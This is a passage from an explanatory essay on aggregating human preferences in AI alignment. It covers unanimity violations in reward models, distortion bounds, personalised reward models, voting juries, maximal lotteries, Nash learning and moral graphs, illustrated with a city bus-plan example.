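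Flexibility therefore helps when the set of answers is small, but for any fixed formula of these kinds, some larger set causes the problem again. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers, the type of network used in language models. The theorems don't show how often the problem occurs.

Better data can help more. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison as the difference between its two answers' features, which has a direction and a length. They prove that a weighted sum respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths. The proof also requires that at least two people have different priorities, and that the penalty is convex, smooth, never decreasing, bounded below and rising at a tie. The guarantee includes pairs of answers that nobody has compared.

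The proof relies on symmetry. With such even data and weights of a fixed overall size, the penalty from one person's choices depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and that person's own weights, and it falls as the angle shrinks. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, the developer could reduce the penalty for every person by turning them towards everybody's weights at once, so the original weights couldn't have been the best fit.

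The developer can easily make the differences equal in length by dividing each one by its length before fitting the model. This alone puts Y above Z in the example with five readers, but it isn't enough in general, because the directions of the differences matter too. Evening out the directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, and covering hundreds of features evenly would be hard.

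Even with ideal data, the fitted score can rank outcomes differently from the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether this is a fault. If 51% of people have one set of weights and 49% have another, always following the majority means ignoring nearly half of them.

### Choosing a ranking that respects unanimity

A developer can also change the rule instead of the data. Ge and colleagues first tried fitting the weights only to the majority's choice on each pair. This method matches all the majority's choices whenever some set of weights can, but it can still reverse a unanimous preference. They prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority has this weakness, because it treats a unanimous vote the same as a narrow one.

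Their solution combines the Copeland rule with a list of unanimous preferences:

1. Count how many majority contests each answer wins.
2. Put the answer with the most wins first, provided that some set of weights can rank it first and still respect every unanimous preference. If none can, try the answer with the next most wins.
3. Fill second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continue down the ranking.

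With the five readers, this gives the ranking W, X, Y, Z, which a score based only on helpfulness can produce. The rule also guarantees that an answer ranked first by a majority of people comes first, and that moving the winner up someone's ranking can't make it lose. But it doesn't account for the size of each majority, and it requires the majority's choice on every pair, so developers would often have to estimate those choices from samples.

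The rule also requires at least one set of weights that respects every unanimous preference. Such weights exist if each person's ranking comes from a weighted sum, but real people's rankings may not. Suppose everyone ranks the answer at 1 on the line first, the answer at 2 second, and the answer at 0 last. No weight gives that ranking, so the rule can't return a weight.

### Measuring what the features can't express

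Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, allow for such cases by adding an adjustment, called *slack*, to each answer's score:

r(x) = w1·f1(x) + ... + wn·fn(x) + ε(x)

The method finds the weights that give the smallest total absolute slack. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, and whenever everyone or a majority prefers a to b, r(a) must exceed r(b) by at least a chosen margin η. Finding these weights is a *linear programme*, a standard type of problem that computers can solve efficiently. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops enough majority preferences to break it, but never a unanimous one.

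This example uses the three answers on the line and a margin of 1. A weight of 0.5 gives them scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding 1.5 to the middle answer raises it to 2, which produces the ranking everybody wants. No other solution has a smaller total.

For m answers, the smallest total slack is never more than η × ⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. That much slack is enough to space the scores η apart around zero while ignoring the features. In the worst cases, at least half that amount is unavoidable. For the three answers, the limits are 1 and 2, and the actual total is 1.5. A small margin η always leads to a small total, so the total is informative only relative to the margin. If the total is zero, some weights produce the required order without slack. A positive total doesn't prove that no weights can produce that order, because the margin may be too large for weights between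 −1 and 1.

The slack has no use for new answers, since each adjustment belongs to one answer in the data. A second version of the programme therefore also penalises the weights for failing to produce the required margins by themselves. A number λ sets the size of this penalty. The total slack then stays below both of these limits:

- η⌊m²/4⌋ + λη × (the number of required preferences)
- (η + Δ√n)⌊m²/4⌋

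Here Δ is the greatest distance between the features of two answers in a required preference, and n is the number of features. The second limit doesn't depend on λ, so the slack stops growing however large the penalty is.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the methods on data in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They used 500 questions and described each statement with 768 features. The table shows how often the weights without slack reversed a preference.

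| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Smallest slack with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The best method reduced reversals by 16.12 percentage points, or about 92%. The features also captured most of what the groups wanted. With the margin used, the first version of the programme needed a total slack of about 0.002. Without the features, it would have needed up to 0.02.

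However, the researchers calculated these figures on the same rankings they used to fit the weights. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, a method can fit quirks of the data that won't carry over to new statements. The comparison also favours the new methods, because they are designed to follow majorities and the Bradley–Terry model isn't. Some of the Bradley–Terry model's reversals may be cases like A and B in the first example, where the Borda count gives a different order from the majority's.

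### What comparisons leave out

All these rules use people's choices, but not how much those choices mattered to them. Suppose that 30% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from B, while the other 70% get 0.1 from B and 0 from A. Each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, choosing A with probability σ(β × (their utility for A − their utility for B)), where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. If β is 10, the large group chooses B 73% of the time and the small group almost always chooses A. B wins 51% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher reward, even though A's average utility is 0.30 and B's is 0.07.

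More comparisons of this kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. B would also win 51% of the time if everybody liked it slightly more than A, and in that case B would be the right choice.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure such losses by the method's *distortion*. This is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. In the example, the ratio is 0.30/0.07, or about 4.3. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the developer has as many comparisons as needed. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

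(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This bound is about 5 when β is 10 and about 1.08 when β is 1. More reliable choices make the bound worse because people's inconsistency shows how strong their preferences are, as it did in Ana's repeated comparisons.

For large β, a policy that always gives the answer with the highest Bradley–Terry reward has a distortion of at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable minimum, and at most a constant times β². These limits don't grow with the number of answers, but the worst-case distortion would if people always chose their favourite.

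Developers usually limit how far training can move a language model from its earlier version. This limit can make the result worse, even compared with the best policy the limit allows. Gölz and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback can grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in each comparison aren't chosen independently, the distortion may have no bound that depends only on β. A method that uses win rates directly instead of a reward keeps the distortion at about β/2.

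### Why a second comparison helps

Collecting only one comparison per person also hides how people disagree. Suppose half the people in one town want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about tone. In another town, half want a formal tone, half want a casual one, and nobody cares about length. If people choose at random when they don't care, every possible comparison splits both towns evenly.

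A developer can tell the towns apart by asking each person two questions. The first offers a long, formal answer or a short, casual one. The second offers a long, casual answer or a short, formal one. People in the first town choose the same length both times, while people in the second choose the same tone. A developer who wants to avoid answers that half the town dislikes then knows whether to compromise on length or on tone.

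*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. One comparison per person is enough to find people's average weights, and therefore the answer with the highest average utility. It is not enough to find how widely utilities vary between people. Two comparisons per person are enough to find the whole distribution of weights. One comparison is also enough for this if people respond only when their preference is strong.

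One comparison from each person reveals the direction of people's average weights if the questions cover all directions evenly. For each choice, the developer subtracts the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's. The average of these differences points in that direction.

This seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues, who show that one comparison per person can't reliably find the answer that is best on average. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about strength of preference. Ge and colleagues' 2026 paper assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that everyone's weights have the same overall size. In effect, the developer has already decided how to compare one person's gain with another's. The example with the 30% would violate that assumption if the library had only one feature, because that group's weight would have to be ten times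 the size of everyone else's.

The second comparison also helps only if the developer records that the same person made both. Gölz and colleagues find that ordinary reward modelling has the same minimum distortion however many comparisons each person makes, because it pools everyone's comparisons. Halpern and colleagues mention other information that could help, such as which of three answers people think is best and how long they take to decide.

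### How much the worst cases matter

The Borda count and the effect of paraphrases can change the winner in any dataset where people disagree, even if the group of people isn't unusual. However, a large reward model with shared parameters will only approximate the result we would get if each score could be set independently.

Reward models probably reverse unanimous preferences less often. The more people compare two answers, the less likely they are to agree completely, and with n features a weighted sum can usually rank any n + 1 answers in any order. Nasipuri and colleagues measured a rate of 2.24%, but their test used groups of five and a simple score on fixed features. Developers often train the features along with the weights, and these papers don't measure how often a full-sized reward model makes the same mistake.

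Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The five readers could instead be two principles with weights of 4 and 1. A reversal would then mean that the model prefers an answer that is worse by every principle. Developers can check for this by collecting the pairs where all the principles agree and counting how many the reward model gets wrong.

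It is harder to judge how much distortion matters, because β depends on a scale of utility that nobody observes. In the worst cases, a majority with weak preferences outvotes a minority with strong ones. Developers can't tell from pooled comparisons whether this is happening, so they need to ask at least some people how strong their preferences are.

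## Alternatives to one score for everyone

Using a single score for a group means overruling some of its members, but not every decision needs a shared score. A chatbot can answer each user in a different tone, while residents who disagree about their city's bus network still have to share it.

### Which decisions can differ by person

Suppose 51% of users prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer another. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues describe the options for a developer who can't tell users apart. Always giving the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users, and alternating between the two disappoints everyone about half the time. A developer who knows what each user prefers can avoid both problems.

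The council can't do this with its bus plan. Even if it knew every resident's weights exactly, it would still face the cycle among P, Q and R. A group making such a decision still has to choose an aggregation rule after it has built personal profiles.

Some decisions have a personal part and a shared part. A journey-planning app can suggest the fastest route to Ana and the one with the fewest steps to Chi, although both routes depend on the network the council chose. Chatbots also make some shared decisions. If a user wants help writing threats to a neighbour, the answer affects the neighbour too, so the user's profile shouldn't determine the answer.

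### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto and colleagues give each person an additive score over the same learned features. Their *reward-feature model* works in two stages:

1. *Training.* Many raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer records an anonymous ID with each choice. The model learns the features and every rater's weights together, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. *Adaptation.* The developer freezes the features. A new user compares a few dozen pairs, and the model fits only that user's weights.

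Rater IDs matter during training. If half the raters like long answers and half like short ones, representing length does little to help a model predict their pooled choices, so the model may not learn to represent it. In one test, refitting the final layer of an ordinary shared reward model to each new user did not improve its predictions of that user's choices.

Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between a model's average error on the training data and its average error across the whole population:

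gap ≤ (1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(A/n + B))]

Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. A measures how much the error varies across one rater's answers, and B measures how much the average error varies between raters. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, where g = ln(2/δ).

Collecting more answers from each rater reduces only A/n, so the bound levels off, whereas adding raters brings it toward zero. Suppose A, B and δ are all 0.05. With 100 raters giving 10 answers each, the bound is 0.077. Collecting 1,000 answers from each of those raters reduces it only to 0.074, but collecting 10 answers from each of 10,000 raters reduces it to 0.006.

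For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different rater. But a developer shouldn't go as far as collecting only one comparison per rater, because that gives very little information about each rater's weights. The bound applies to a model chosen before seeing the data. If the developer uses the data to pick the best of many models, the guarantee weakens as the number of models grows. Personal models give the developer more models to choose from, so if everyone agrees, a personal model may need more data than a shared one without predicting any better.

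The main experiments used simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 simple properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had to learn its own features without access to these 13. After 10 comparisons from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same 10 comparisons, did no better than chance, though current language models might do better. With 30 comparisons and at least 32 learned features, accuracy hardly fell as users' tastes became more varied.

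In another test, the researchers used existing reward models in place of users, since each reflects the choices of a group of real people. With 50 comparisons, personal weights usually matched or beat a shared model. The researchers had removed the examples on which nearly all the reward models agreed, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested almost the same design on people. It calls the design *low-rank reward modelling* because a small number of shared reward functions generate everyone's scores. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted the choices of users outside the training data.

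| Users | Comparisons from each new user | One shared model | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Simulated, similar tastes | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| People rating summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulations favor the method because the researchers built the simulated users as weighted sums of ten reward models, which is the form the method assumes. The results for real people are more useful, but they vary between datasets. Four comparisons helped more on PRISM than 50 did on summaries, perhaps because PRISM's participants discussed contentious topics and had more to disagree about.

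Personal weights can't make up for a missing feature, and the frozen features may leave out anything the training raters never disagreed about. Halpern and colleagues warn that even a system that fits each user well could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already think, and they note calls to limit personalisation.

### Letting personal models vote

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a way to make shared decisions using personal reward models. A language model drafts several responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As people's values change, the developer asks new participants a few questions, fits each person's weights on the same features, and adds their models to the pool of jurors.

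In May 2026, Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each person had weights on six moral concerns, including care, loyalty and purity, drawn from distributions that Freedman wrote by hand. The fitted models put 86–91% of pairs of responses in the right order. Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, using four voting rules.

Juries from a single century usually chose the same response under every rule. Juries that mixed the centuries did so on only one of the three questions. On the other two, plurality and instant-runoff voting, which depend on first places, usually chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while the Borda count and the Copeland rule usually chose the 20th-century jury's. Freedman acknowledges that three questions and simulated voters can't show how often this would happen in practice. But the developer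 still has to choose a rule, and the choice matters most when the jury is diverse.

Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury's values can lag behind the population's. If the jury comes from the last five rounds of recruitment, this lag adds an error of at most twice the largest change in values between rounds. Sampling and fitting add other errors. However, the proof covers only values expressed in the original features, so a system built in 1956 could recruit new jurors every year and still have no feature for online privacy.

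### Choosing by lottery

When majority preferences form a cycle, so that every option loses to some other option, a voting rule that picks a single winner has to go against some majority. A *maximal lottery* instead picks the winner at random, with probabilities that depend on the votes. The *margin* of one option over another is the share of people who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. A lottery is maximal if, against each option, the average margin of the lottery's options, weighted by their probabilities, is at least zero.

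Here are the margins for Ana, Ben and Chi, showing the plan in each row against the plan in each column:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Q | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| R | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

Suppose the lottery picks the plans with probabilities p, q and r. Then:

1. Against P, the average margin is (r − q)/3, so r must be at least q.
2. Against Q, it is (p − r)/3, so p must be at least r.
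3. Against R, it is (q − p)/3, so q must be at least p.

All three hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each plan gets a one-in-three chance.

Uneven majorities change the odds. Suppose that among 100 residents, P beats Q by 70 to 30, Q beats R by 60 to 40, and R beats P by 60 to 40. In a three-way cycle, each plan's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so P and Q get 25% each and R gets 50%. P's large win over Q helps R, because Q is the only plan that beats R.

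If one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. If an exact copy of an option is added, the two split the probability the original had, so developers needn't worry about identical answers. A near-copy can still change the lottery, because even a tiny difference can decide how people vote.

A lottery suits repeated choices better than a single choice like the bus plan. The council would draw only once, and a majority would still prefer another plan to the one drawn. The lottery also doesn't account for how much each plan matters to people. If residents' scores can be compared with each other, the lottery's average total is 16.8, below the 17.6 that R would give for certain.

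#### Nash learning

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the same idea to training language models and tests it on summarising text. It uses a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, instead of one that gives each answer a score. It then looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. To find one, it trains the language model by comparing its answers with those of other versions of itself. In one of the proposed algorithms, the other version is a mixture of the current model and the one training started from.

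This is the method that Gölz and colleagues found to have the lowest possible distortion when each person makes only one comparison. The proof is short. Take β, the reliability of people's choices, to be 10, with utilities between 0 and 1 as before:

1. The probability that someone prefers answer x to answer y exceeds one half by at most about 2.5 × (their utility for x) − 0.5 × (their utility for y).
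2. Averaging over everyone gives the same limit for x's win rate, with average utilities in place of individual ones.
3. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy. So 2.5 × (its average utility) − 0.5 × (the best policy's average utility) can't be negative.

The best policy is therefore at most about five times as good. The same proof works when the developer limits how far training can move the model, as long as the comparison is with the best policy within that limit.

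However, a policy that delivers a fifth of the possible utility would still meet the guarantee. In the earlier example, where a minority cared a lot about answer A and a majority cared slightly about B, Nash learning would make the same mistake as the reward model and choose B.

Using one score for everyone also doesn't protect minorities. If people split 51–49 between two answers, the system gives the more popular one every time. Halpern and colleagues describe how developers can preserve such splits by fitting several reward models whose combined choices match the observed shares. The system can then show several answers, draft a consensus statement, or sample from the policies in proportion. Someone still has to choose a single option for decisions such as a bus plan.

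### Agreeing on limits

People who disagree about what is best may still agree about what is unacceptable. The council could ask each resident for constraints and then choose the best plan that meets them all. For example, Ana might require at least 5 points for speed, Ben at least 5 for low cost and Chi at least 4 for step-free access.

| Plan | Ana's limit | Ben's limit | Chi's limit | Sum of scores |
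|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (8, 6, 2) | Meets | Meets | Fails | 15.8 |
| Q (5, 4, 8) | Meets | Fails | Meets | 16.9 |
| R (3, 9, 5) | Fails | Meets | Meets | 17.6 |
| M (6.5, 5, 5) | Meets | Meets | Meets | 16.35 |

None of the three original plans is acceptable to everyone, but the compromise plan M is, even though adding up the scores would never have picked it. The limits also remove the need to compare Ana's gains with Ben's, at least until more than one plan is acceptable to everyone.

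Small changes to the residents' limits can leave no acceptable plan. Suppose the city can't afford any plan whose three feature scores add up to more than 17. The residents' limits add up to 14, which leaves some room. If each resident asks for 6 points on their own feature, the limits add up to 18 and no plan passes, although none of the demands is extreme.

The problem grows with the number of people. If each resident independently rules out a random 10% of plans, 73% remain with three residents, but only about 0.5% remain with 50. Real objections overlap, so the set of remaining plans would usually shrink more slowly. But no plans remain if even one resident rejects them all.

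The council could require only that most residents accept a plan. With a threshold of two out of three, P, Q and R all pass again, and R has the highest total even though Ana rejected it. The threshold is therefore an aggregation rule too, and it is risky for people in Chi's position because a majority can override a limit that determines whether they can use the bus at all. The law could protect that limit while the council negotiates over the rest.

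Requiring unanimity protects everyone's limits, but it also lets residents veto plans they merely dislike by claiming stricter limits than they have. Before overruling anyone, the council can ask which limits people would relax and look for new plans. If it can't find a plan within everyone's limits, it has to decide whose limits to override.

Some software systems already separate limits from choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which programs negotiate on people's behalf. Norms define which agreements are valid, the programs negotiate within those norms, and a further layer tracks whether agreements respect them. The design doesn't guarantee that people's limits leave anything to agree on.

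### Collecting values instead of preferences

Another approach is to ask people what they think matters in a situation and which considerations are wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* with 500 people chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that a chatbot might get: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose 10-year-old refused to do homework, and one from a user asking what weapons the January 6th rioters had used.

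The process had three steps:

1. *Interview.* A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked what the participant would pay attention to when answering. It turned the reply into a "values card", a short list of considerations that mattered to them for their own sake. Someone who began with "pro-choice" might end up with a card about helping the girl decide without pushing an agenda.
2. *Comparison.* GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context it applied to.
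3. *Ranking.* The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which Google developed for web pages. A value ranks highly if people consider it wiser than other values that rank highly.

The result, called a *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants typically took 15 minutes, and 97% produced a card. Afterwards, 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position. Participants also rated the process more highly than people rated a comparable one in which they voted on each other's written principles.

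PageRank sometimes gave more influence to participants with relevant experience. "Informed autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had considered an abortion. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, it rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

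The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so people may have agreed because the story was persuasive. Showing other participants a story in which the change goes in the opposite direction, and seeing whether they agreed with that too, would help test this. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's biases could affect the results, and that the method might not work as well in countries with very different cultures.

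The study also measured what people thought of the process and the graph, not how a model trained on the graph would behave. When the study was published, the researchers were still training a model on a larger graph and didn't yet know whether users would prefer it.

Majority votes create the arrows in a moral graph and PageRank combines them, although Klingefjord and colleagues present the graph as an alternative to aggregating values by vote. A moral graph can also contain cycles. Theirs had one small cycle, and they ignored the cycle's arrows when they ranked the values. For conflicts that no wiser value resolves, they suggest training separate personalised models or using another method, such as voting. A chatbot's developer could do either, but the council would have to vote.
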